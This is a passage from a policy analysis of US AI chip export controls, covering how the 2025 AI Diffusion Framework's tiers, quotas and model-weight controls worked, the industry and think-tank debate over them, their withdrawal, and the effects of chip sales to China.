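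The events of 2026 count against this argument. The United States offered China a much better chip than anything Huawei makes, and the Chinese government kept most of the shipments out to reduce its dependence on American technology. It evidently wants self-sufficiency whether or not Washington sells. Huawei also lacked the memory to make many more chips, even with more orders, so Nvidia's sales would mostly have added to China's supply without taking customers from Huawei. Supporters of sales can answer that the controls had already pushed China toward self-sufficiency. The A800, H800 and H20 had each become unavailable or uncertain within about two years, so a Chinese official had good reason not to rely on the H200. Testing this explanation would require knowing what Beijing would have done without the controls.

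The argument that the controls deprive Nvidia of money for research depends on Nvidia having chips it cannot sell elsewhere. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that chips are so scarce that each one exported to China leaves one fewer for American companies and democratic allies. If so, Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers, and the controls cost it little. BIS recognized the risk of this trade-off when it required exporters to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. CNAS's argument would no longer hold if a slump in AI spending left Nvidia with unsold chips.

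The evidence suggests that the controls have done a good deal for aim 1 by limiting China's computing power, but much less to stop China from building capable models. Their effect on aim 4 is mostly negative inside China, where Nvidia has lost market share. The effect elsewhere has been small so far, because Huawei can't meet demand at home and has few chips to export.

### What sales to China mean for the middle group

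The main reason to restrict chip sales to countries like Vietnam is that the chips might leak from there to China. Such leaks matter less when China can buy more chips openly. In the hypothetical Belmora case, licenses and inspections kept 880 chips a year from reaching the restricted state but led to 8,000 lost sales. In six months, US officials approved 1,000 times as many chips for China as those controls stopped in a year. If China had received them all, it would be hard to justify delays for Belmoran buyers of the same chip.

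Selling chips to China also weakens the United States' bargaining position under aim 3. A middle-group country asked to improve its security or remove Chinese equipment can point out that the United States is itself selling to China. And if chips are scarce, those sold to China can't be used to reward other countries. CNAS argues that the United States should export aggressively to allies and democratic partners, because American AI companies need data centers there too.

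There are two good replies. Licensed chips come with conditions, such as screening of remote users, that don't apply to smuggled ones, although American officials would find these conditions hard to check inside China. The stronger reply is that the 2026 rule allows licensed sales only of chips with a TPP below 21,000. Nvidia's newer B300 performs about 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 54,000. China can't legally buy the B300, so a leak from a middle country would give it a chip it couldn't otherwise get.

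Selling the H200 to China therefore weakens the case for restricting the H200 in the middle group of countries, but barely affects the case for restricting newer chips. To be consistent, a government could raise the limit for the middle group whenever it relaxed the one for China. But Beijing's import restrictions and Nvidia's halt kept most of the approved chips out of mainland China, so smugglers still had a reason to bring in even the H200.

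## How the three tiers of the AI Diffusion Framework worked

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 covered China and other countries where the US government believed even a few advanced chips could help a military. Buyers in most of the world could still get as many chips as they could afford. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the controls to large clusters of chips almost everywhere and to the most advanced AI models. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) called the framework one of the administration's most ambitious economic and technological policies.

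BIS worried that any chip or model abroad might end up in the wrong hands, and Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. But it also recognized that foreign companies needed chips to benefit from AI, and that American developers needed data centers abroad to serve them. BIS therefore let chips spread widely in small numbers and reserved the largest clusters for countries and companies it trusted.

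The rule required companies to comply from May 15, 2025, and gave them until January 15, 2026, to meet the strictest security conditions. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In August 2026, the online Code of Federal Regulations still contained the exception for partner countries, according to eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

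### Who was in each group

| Group | Members | Starting position for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted (Tier 1) | The United States and 18 partners: Canada; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand; and, in Europe, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland | No license for most buyers, and no limit on quantity |
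| Middle (Tier 2) | Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Limits on quantity, which buyers could raise by meeting conditions |
| Restricted (Tier 3) | Macau and the countries in D:5, the arms embargo group, such as China and Russia | Presumption of denial, as before |

The tier numbers are commentators' shorthand. BIS chose the partners by two criteria. The government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the shared interests of the United States and its allies. The criteria are loosely worded, and they don't explain on their own why Spain qualified and Portugal did not.

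The trusted group was smaller than tier 1 of the 1996 computer controls, which began with 28 countries. Mexico and Poland were in that tier by 1999, but the 2025 rule put them in the middle group. South Korea moved up, from tier 2 of the computer controls to the trusted group.

### A license requirement for the whole world

The rule began by requiring a license to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, even Canada. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high performance density. Less powerful chips stayed under the older, narrower country-based controls.

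BIS then exempted the buyers it trusted. The exemption let BIS attach conditions to each sale and learn where the chips were going, though leaving partner countries out of the requirement would have been simpler. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS also merged the existing headquarters rule for these chips into the worldwide requirement, so Chinese companies abroad still faced a presumption of denial.

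Buyers outside the restricted group could get chips in several ways. The table converts the limits into H100s, at a TPP of about 15,800 each.

| Route | Limit | Counted against the host country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for partner countries | None | No allocation applied |
| Exception for chip and server manufacturing | None | No |
| Exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (1,700 H100s) | No |
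| License in a middle country | 790 million TPP for the whole country through 2027 (50,000) | Yes |
| License in a middle country with a signed agreement | Up to 1.58 billion TPP (100,000) | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company in each country, rising to 5.06 billion (40,000, rising to 320,000) | No |
| Universal validated end user | A share of the company's total computing power | No |

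### The three exceptions

The partner-country exception applied only to buyers both located and headquartered in partner countries, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify. The buyer had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies outside its corporate group. It also had to promise not to rent those companies enough computing power to train a model covered by the rule's new control. Sellers had to send this certificate to BIS only for buyers receiving at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The White House's statement that "no restrictions" applied to sales to the 18 partners was nearly true.

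The small-order exception covered buyers such as universities and hospitals, and the White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to qualify. BIS judged that the quantities were well below what a company needs to train the most advanced models, and a rough calculation supports this:

1. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of that.
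2. At that rate, 1,700 chips perform about 6.7 × 10^17 operations per second.
3. They would need about 4.7 years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the rule began to control models.

To stop buyers from getting around the annual limit, BIS counted all of a parent company's purchases together, from every seller, and required sellers to ship directly to the buyer instead of through a distributor. Sellers also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. But the buyer's own certificate was the main evidence that it had not reached the limit. Ten shell companies with no visible connection could together have imported 17,000 chips a year.

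The manufacturing exception protected supply chains that run through middle countries. A private company in Malaysia, for example, could receive any number of chips to build into servers, as long as it didn't use them to train models and the finished products weren't going to restricted countries. It had to keep count of the chips that entered and left each factory. An older exception covered powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as graphics cards for gamers. BIS extended it to every country outside the restricted group.

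### The country allocation

Buyers in a middle country who wanted more than a small order needed a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed to that country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and would refuse further licenses after that. The allocation covered three years and was the same for every middle country, so India and Malta could each have about 50,000 H100s.

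Buyers in a country shared its allocation, so a company might have tried to reserve chips before its competitors did. To discourage this, BIS required a purchase order with each application and limited most licenses to one year instead of the usual four. It also promised to publish how much of each country's allocation was left. Chips that buyers lost, broke, moved or resold no longer counted against the country's allocation, which freed that amount for new purchases.

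BIS said the allocation would let middle countries develop any model short of the frontier, but whether it would depended on how far the frontier moved. By the calculation above, a single company with all 50,000 H100s could have performed 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS presumably expected either that the leading models would use far more computing power than that by 2027, or that several buyers would divide the chips.

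A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. The White House said these agreements would align the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with American efforts. No government had signed by February 25, 2025, when the list of such countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) was still empty. The rule had appeared only six weeks earlier, so the empty list is weak evidence of whether the offer would have worked.

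### Universal and national validated end users

A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024. The 2025 rule split it into a universal version for companies from the trusted group and a national version for companies from any country outside the restricted group.

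Universal status let a company such as Microsoft build data centers anywhere outside the restricted countries under a single authorization. BIS planned to decide on complete applications within 30 days, and the company had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. In return, it had to accept limits on where it put its AI computing power:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside the trusted group.
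- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside the trusted group.
- An American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American company with computing power equal to 1 million H100s could therefore put up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of these could be in middle countries, with at most 70,000 in any one, so the company would have needed at least four such countries to use the full 250,000. Because the limits were shares, a company that built more at home could also build more abroad.

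The White House estimated that the 7 percent share would amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. It was probably counting chips across several host countries, since 200,000 chips in one country would be 7 percent of a total of nearly 3 million.

National status covered one company in one country, so a company that wanted to build in another country had to apply again. Each approved company had its own limit, which grew every quarter until 2027.

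| Period | Limit in millions of TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
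| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These figures limit the total a company could have installed, so one quarter's figure could not be added to the next. BIS set each limit at about the cluster size it thought a developer would have needed 12 months earlier to train the most advanced models. The limit of 320,000 for early 2027 therefore implies that BIS expected a leading training cluster to have about that many H100s, or their equivalent, in early 2026. If leading developers had built larger clusters sooner than BIS expected, validated companies would have fallen further behind than it intended, unless it revised the table.

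By 2027, one approved company could have had more than six times its whole country's default allocation. Several approved companies could also operate in the same country, each with its own limit. This made national status much more valuable than an ordinary license and gave companies a strong reason to accept its security conditions.

The rule was inconsistent about whether a company's government had to cooperate. Its application procedure stated that the United States "may" seek assurances from that government before approving the company. But the guidelines for validated companies made national status available only if the two governments had an arrangement, and BIS could revoke the status if either government withdrew from it. On the stricter reading, a well-run company could have lost its chip supply because of a diplomatic dispute.

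### What validated companies had to promise

Some conditions concerned the company's relationships. It could have no ties to the military or intelligence services of a restricted country. It had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in those countries, and on anything the US Federal Communications Commission listed as a security risk, such as Huawei equipment. Even if it was not American, it had to follow American limits on investing in certain Chinese technology companies. It also had to disclose all but very small investments in it from restricted countries.

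Other conditions concerned the buildings and the staff. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The company needed guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country, and it needed a plan to prevent the seizure of its chips.

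The company also had to report twice a year how many chips it had and where they were. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 500 kilometers away. This would detect a chip that had moved to another continent, but not necessarily one that had crossed a nearby border.

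BIS set unusually specific rules for protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Companies had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for all the weights to be copied out within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, the threshold is about 63,000 bytes per second (10^12 ÷ 15.8 million seconds), far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

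### The control on model weights

The same concern led BIS to control exports of the weights themselves. A thief can copy weights in moments and send them anywhere, and officials can't get them back. BIS also worried that someone with the weights could remove a model's safeguards against helping to make weapons.

The control covered the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for companies based outside the trusted group. Companies based in the trusted group needed no license and could store the weights in any country outside the restricted group, provided the facility met the main security conditions. Under the rule, BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips. An Emirati developer that trained such a model in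 Abu Dhabi would therefore have needed American permission to send it to a partner in India.

BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could also adapt an open model without losing the exemption, as long as the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations used in the original training, whichever was higher.

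A closed model was also exempt from the control if it was no more capable than the best open model, since there would be little point in stealing it. The threshold for control therefore rose as open models improved. With open models only months behind in late 2026, many closed models would have been free to export within a year of release. That fits BIS's stated aim of giving the government time to understand each generation of models before it spread, but it wouldn't have stopped other countries from getting any given level of ability for long.

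The number of training operations is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. BIS called it "a reasonable proxy" and promised to consider better ones. As training methods become more efficient, a developer can build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the control would not cover it.

Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet. A hospital in Brazil could pay for access to the best closed model, because the weights stayed on the developer's computers. But cloud companies had to watch for customers who might train a controlled model in the United States and take it abroad. BIS told them to treat a parent company based outside the trusted group as a warning sign.

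### Three orders from one company

Suppose a cloud company in Belmora, the hypothetical middle-group country, orders 1,000 H100s in the summer of 2025, another 40,000 that autumn and another 150,000 at the end of the year. No one else in Belmora has used any of the country's allocation, and the government has not signed an agreement.

1. **1,000 chips.** The order comes to 15.8 million TPP (1,000 × 15,800), which is below the small-order limit of 26.9 million. The company signs a certificate and buys directly from the seller, which notifies BIS before shipping. Nothing counts against Belmora's allocation, and the company can buy about 700 more chips this way before the end of the year.
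2. **40,000 chips.** This order comes to 632 million TPP, so the seller applies for a license and BIS presumes approval. The chips use up 80 percent of Belmora's 790 million. That leaves 158 million, or 10,000 chips, for every other licensed buyer in the country until the end of 2027. If Belmora signed an agreement and got the full increase, 60,000 chips would be left.
3. **150,000 chips.** This order comes to 2.37 billion TPP, which is three times Belmora's allocation and well above even the doubled one. BIS would refuse a license, so the company has to become a national validated end user.

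The company could have sought national status before its second order. The limit for that status was 100,000 chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, so all 40,000 would have fit without using any of Belmora's allocation. The company would have had to meet the security conditions sooner, but its competitors at home could still have bought chips under license.

If BIS approves the company by the end of 2025, it still can't take all 150,000 chips at once. The 41,000 it already has presumably count toward the limit, because the limit applies to everything installed, so it can add only 59,000 in the fourth quarter. The running total of new chips can rise to 79,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and 129,000 in the second. The company can complete the order in the third quarter, when the limit reaches 220,000.

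None of these new chips count against Belmora's allocation, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The 40,000 chips from the second order probably still count, because BIS kept a running total of the chips it had licensed.

The company would then have 191,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days at the same 40 percent efficiency. But as a validated end user, it couldn't train a closed model of that size in Belmora without BIS's permission. It could run existing models for customers, train smaller ones and make limited changes to larger ones.

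The Belmoran company could also rent computing power from an American company with universal status. To put 150,000 chips in Belmora without exceeding the 7 percent limit, the American company would need about 2.1 million chips in total. It couldn't train a controlled model for the Belmoran company, because the ban covered services for customers from outside the trusted group.

### Which aims the provisions served

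In the RAND paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Lennart Heim describes three objectives that seem to compete: keeping the United States and its partners in the lead, managing security risks, and letting useful technology spread. Heim writes that the framework tried to achieve all three by using computing power as leverage.

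| Aim | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep chips from restricted states | Worldwide license requirement, buyers' certificates, headquarters tests and checks on location |
| 2. Keep the largest clusters under trusted jurisdiction | Country allocations, the 25, 7 and 50 percent limits, and the ban on training the largest closed models outside the trusted group |
| 3. Get buyers to accept security standards and alignment | Larger allocations for governments that signed agreements, and national status for companies that met the conditions |
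| 4. Keep foreign buyers on American technology | Exceptions for partners and small orders, presumption of approval within the allocation, and universal status |

The rule was strongest on aim 2. The White House wrote of "keeping frontier training at home," and nearly every number in the rule limited how large a cluster could grow outside the trusted group. These limits had less to do with smuggling. In the earlier Belmora example, 1,000 chips a year leaked to a restricted state, and a single buyer could have imported that many as a small order. BIS would have known about the shipment in advance but would not have reviewed a license application.

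On aim 3, the design avoided a weakness of the Cold War agreements with neutral countries, whose companies could often buy from CoCom members other than the United States. The United States also claimed authority over foreign-made AI chips, so a Swiss or Indian company had few alternative suppliers. The rule offered rewards to companies as well as governments, and the largest came in stages that a company could plan for.

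Aim 4 conflicted with the limits. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails," and Heim pointed out that the framework gave Tier 1 computing companies a leading position abroad. A customer in Belmora could rent chips from an American cloud company without drawing on the national allocation, while a local company had to compete for a share of the 50,000 chips or pass a demanding security review. This arrangement would have kept customers on American chips, but it would also have given governments that wanted their own AI industry a reason to look for another supplier.

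## The dispute over the AI Diffusion Framework and its withdrawal

The US Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with it. Nobody bought chips under its caps, so every claim about their effects is a forecast. Later events provide only indirect evidence about some of these forecasts, because they happened without the caps.

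Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" in January 2025, and Microsoft criticized the caps a month later in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. In March, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs sent the White House proposed changes to the rule (Lehane, 2025). Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule in April and asked the government to tighten it. In May, *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, by two Carnegie researchers, argued for a simpler version (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, also supported the framework, in a comment dated two days after the government had dropped it.

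| Who | Would have kept | Would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nothing | Drop the whole rule |
| Microsoft | Security standards for data centers | Drop the caps, and stop putting friendly countries in a second tier |
| OpenAI's Lehane | Three tiers | End country caps, and limit the middle group to countries with a record of diversion |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Three tiers and most caps | Enlarge the trusted group, and shrink license-free orders |
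| Foundation for Defense of Democracies | The framework | Publish criteria for better access |
| Anthropic | The framework, on schedule | Shrink license-free orders, and let countries move up |

Some of these positions fit the companies' interests. Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents them out around the world, so caps would have cost both business. Anthropic buys computing power, which it said was in short supply, and chips that couldn't be exported would have been easier to get in the United States. But OpenAI also needed more chips, and it wanted to end the country caps.

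### Would the caps have cut smuggling?

Anthropic argued that only a worldwide license requirement could deal with the shell companies that Chinese buyers set up in third countries to exploit gaps in the controls. It cited a Singaporean fraud case involving $390 million worth of servers with Nvidia chips. It also cited smugglers who sent 53,000 chips to China through a South Korean company, but this example is weak because the chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each, which is far too cheap for advanced AI chips.

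Harithas, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explained in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* that American officials can't inspect every data center in the world, but adding caps to a license requirement could limit how many spare chips there are for smugglers to buy.

Nvidia replied that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would even control technology found in gaming computers. The gaming complaint was mostly wrong, because the rule exempted gaming cards everywhere outside the restricted group. Microsoft objected more convincingly that the security standards would keep chips away from careless or dishonest operators, while the caps would also limit honest ones. For example, a licensed chip in a well-guarded Swiss data center would have counted as much toward Switzerland's cap as one that a trader secretly planned to resell.

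The rule's supporters saw a different weakness, in the exception that let each buyer in a middle country import about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to cut this to about 300 and then double it each year for three years as chips improved. A rough calculation, using Epoch AI's median estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, suggests how much the limit mattered:

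1. At 1,700 chips per buyer per year, 660,000 chips would take about 390 full annual orders (660,000 ÷ 1,700).
2. Spread over three years, that is about 130 shell companies.
3. At a constant 300 chips, it would take 2,200 orders, or about 730 shell companies.

Organizing 130 shell companies would have been difficult but possible for an industry of that size. BIS would have received notice of the larger shipments, but smugglers would not have had to apply for a license. The caps would therefore probably have reduced smuggling less than the worldwide reporting that came with them, unless BIS had also lowered the small-order limit.

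The case for covering the whole world was stronger than the case for the caps. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States had tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly to stop diversion, and that smuggling had since appeared in Southeast Asia. They predicted that controls on Malaysia and Thailand would push smuggling to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. When BIS imposed such controls in November 2026, it included Indonesia and Brazil. BIS evidently shared the concern, though listing a country doesn't prove that smuggling has moved there.

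### Would they have kept the largest clusters at home?

The caps were most likely to succeed at influencing where companies built data centers, because they restricted this directly. Anthropic compared data centers to chip factories. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Anthropic expected subsidies and plentiful energy to draw data centers abroad in the same way. It warned that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centers to run its AI models and perhaps to train them.

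Microsoft answered that it was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and that most of its computing power would stay there anyway. SemiAnalysis figures cited by CSIS support this for the wider industry. The United States already had over 50 percent of AI data center capacity, and the trusted group as a whole had over 75 percent. Those are almost exactly the minimum shares the rule set for American companies with universal status.

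The caps would therefore have mostly preserved the existing distribution. That weakens Microsoft's complaint about the burden, but it also means their benefit depended on Anthropic being right that the industry was about to move.

Some companies would still have had to change their plans. Oracle intended to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably exceed the 7 percent limit for a single middle-tier country. Because the limit was a percentage, it favored the largest companies. A company with 3 million H100s could have put 210,000 in Malaysia, while one with 300,000 could have put only 21,000 there, too few for a large data center campus.

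Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have scrapped the 7 percent limit because they thought the security conditions and the 25 percent limit on the whole middle group were enough. This seems a little hasty, since the 25 percent limit alone would let a company put a quarter of its computing power in one Gulf state, whose government could then threaten to seize it. They were more persuasive in opposing limits on close allies, because the United States was struggling to supply enough electricity for new data centers, and Canada, Norway and Australia had power to offer.

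AI computing had not moved abroad on a large scale by 2026, even without the caps, and the United States still had most of the world's capacity. But large data centers take years to build, and the plan to send the United Arab Emirates 500,000 advanced chips a year would provide ten times the framework's default three-year allocation every year. The risk of offshoring to a few rich countries with cheap energy was real, but the risk was much smaller for the hundred or so other countries that the caps covered.

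### Would middle-group governments have turned elsewhere?

Microsoft predicted that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector." It said its customers in middle-group countries were already worried about whether they could buy enough American computing power in the future. A company choosing a supplier for the next ten years has reason to care about a limit it might reach later.

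In the short term, these customers had few alternative suppliers. Even Harithas, who criticized the rule, put Huawei at least one to two generations behind Nvidia. Measured by computing power, Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

The framework would have left some middle-group countries better off. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates, for example, had needed a license for any controlled chip since 2023, and the framework would have let them place small orders without one.

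In the CSIS analysis, Harithas thought middle-group countries might gradually follow a "Third Way" together rather than switch to China, building chips, software and models good enough to end their dependence on Washington. Harithas also identified an incentive that BIS may not have intended. Because the control on model weights exempted open models, an Indian developer could avoid American licensing by publishing its weights. That would strengthen the open-model community, in which Chinese developers were already the most prolific contributors.

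CSIS also warned that the caps would shrink over time, calculating that an allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. This comparison is misleading on its own, because both quantities provide the same total processing performance. The allocation would have become tighter only because leading developers kept using more computing power while the default figure stayed fixed through 2027.

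Companies with national validated end user status would have avoided much of this, since their limit was due to more than triple between the end of 2025 and 2027. But to qualify, they had to give up certain Chinese networking equipment, which many middle-group countries had built into their systems because it was cheap. The resentment would probably have been strongest among companies that could afford large clusters but couldn't afford to replace that equipment.

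The United States never enforced the rule, yet Chinese open models had become the best available by late 2026. Harithas was right to worry about these models, but the rule could at most have hastened their rise. A large switch to Chinese chips was unlikely before 2028. A gradual loss of customers for American models was more plausible and harder for Washington to reverse.

### Was the sorting defensible?

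The framework put 10 members of the European Union in the trusted group and 17 in the middle group, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). European researchers feared that this would disrupt plans to train AI models on the EU's supercomputers. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk." The split would also have been hard to police. Goods cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks, so a chip sold freely to a German buyer could have been taken to Poland.

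The omission of Poland and the Baltic states drew particular criticism because these countries had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Microsoft, which had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland, said leaders there were asking why the United States had put their country in a second tier.

The country groupings can reasonably be defended. A country in the trusted group could import unlimited chips based on buyers' promises, so its customs service and export laws mattered more than its loyalty. CSIS suspected that BIS had unofficially judged countries on this basis. But BIS did not explain its decisions country by country, and the rule did not mention any way for a country to move up, so a country such as Portugal that wanted better terms would not have known what to fix.

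OpenAI, Anthropic, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Carnegie researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy all wanted to correct the framework's ranking of countries, though they proposed different changes. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have moved Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU into the trusted group, and given India a larger allocation because of its size and importance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted BIS to judge countries on their investment screening, export controls and research security, which all affect the risk of diversion. It also wanted countries to get credit for supporting American foreign policy and keeping AI markets open, which would have made the ranking more political.

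Lehane proposed a simpler test: the middle group would contain only countries with a history of letting controlled technology leak. This is easy to explain to an ally, but a country would fail the test only after it had let chips leak. Lehane also wanted members of the trusted group to commit to "democratic AI principles," a phrase at least as vague as any of BIS's criteria.

The choice of countries was the hardest part of the framework to defend. BIS's November 2026 list of countries with a high risk of diversion omits India, Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. A different administration drew up the list for a narrower purpose, but it suggests that the government could have trusted these five countries with little risk of smuggling. Microsoft also named Singapore among the friendly countries that the framework had slighted, but Singapore is on the list.

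### Could BIS have run it?

Under the framework, BIS would have had to keep a running total of chips for well over a hundred countries and decide on companies' applications for universal status within 30 days. CSIS counted 19 sets of requirements for those applicants. Companies seeking national status needed approval from four government departments. Anthropic and Microsoft disagreed about the caps, but both asked for more resources for BIS. According to Just Security, Google wanted the government to avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers."

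Alternatives to the framework could have been more work. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered one in which the government would negotiate separately with each country and make chips one of many bargaining points. The Biden administration had needed months to help arrange a single partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Dozens of such negotiations, with thousands of license applications waiting on them, could have stopped exports by accident. The framework was complicated to read, but it let most orders through without a license.

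BIS would probably have fallen behind on the largest and most sensitive applications, at least in the first year. That would have hurt the companies that had spent the most on meeting its security standards.

### The announcement of May 2025

BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave three reasons for dropping the framework: it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Nvidia, Microsoft and foreign governments had made essentially the same complaints. The announcement did not discuss whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or kept computing clusters in the United States.

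Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to rescind it formally by regulation and later issue a replacement. On the same day, it issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the risks of allowing American chips to be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and ways to prevent chips from being diverted. This guidance could warn companies about existing law, but it was not a substitute for a license requirement.

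The replacement took much longer than the announcement suggested. The government's regulatory agenda said that BIS would rescind "portions" of the framework and issue something "more streamlined." BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The delay could mean that the agency was overstretched, as critics of the framework had feared, or that officials couldn't agree on what they wanted.

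Anthropic had warned that any pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips through third countries, and had asked BIS to leave the rule in force while revising it. The pause lasted 18 months, during which buyers in Malaysia and Thailand could import as many chips as they could afford, so Chinese companies did have that opportunity. The number of extra chips that reached China as a result is unknown.

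### Eighteen months on the books

The press release announcing the withdrawal did not repeal the framework, which stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. Until then, many sales that BIS was allowing still violated the regulation as written.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the Commerce Department had needed to submit to Congress its announcement that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules before they take effect, so that Congress has a chance to overturn them. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that submission was required. It found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action it could review, but that the order not to enforce the framework was a rule because it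 suspended legal requirements for everyone. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department had helped GAO's case by saying that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace."

GAO's opinion did not restart enforcement, and BIS kept its policy. But the opinion left exporters in a less comfortable position, including, for example, any American company that sold 5,000 H100s to a Polish data center in July 2025.

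1. Before the framework, the seller needed no license for Poland.
2. Under the framework, Poland was in the middle group and the order was too large for the small-order exception, so the seller needed a license.
3. BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement, so the seller shipped without one.
4. The government has five years to bring a case. In principle, a later administration could have pursued the seller until July 2030.

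The seller could have argued that it relied on the government's announcement, and a prosecution would have looked unfair. Pillsbury still advised companies to keep checking their sales against the rule, even though the government had publicly disavowed it.

### Whether Chinese subsidiaries had needed licenses

The more serious confusion was about the 2023 headquarters rule, which the Trump administration wanted to keep because it covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. For the most powerful chips, the framework had moved this rule into its worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025, exporters had to work out whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older rule.

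Whether the headquarters rule was suspended hardly mattered for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam, because chips going to Vietnam had needed a license since 2023. In Singapore or Malaysia, the headquarters rule was the only one of the older controls that required a license for an ordinary civilian subsidiary, so if it was suspended, the subsidiary could buy Nvidia's best chips without a license.

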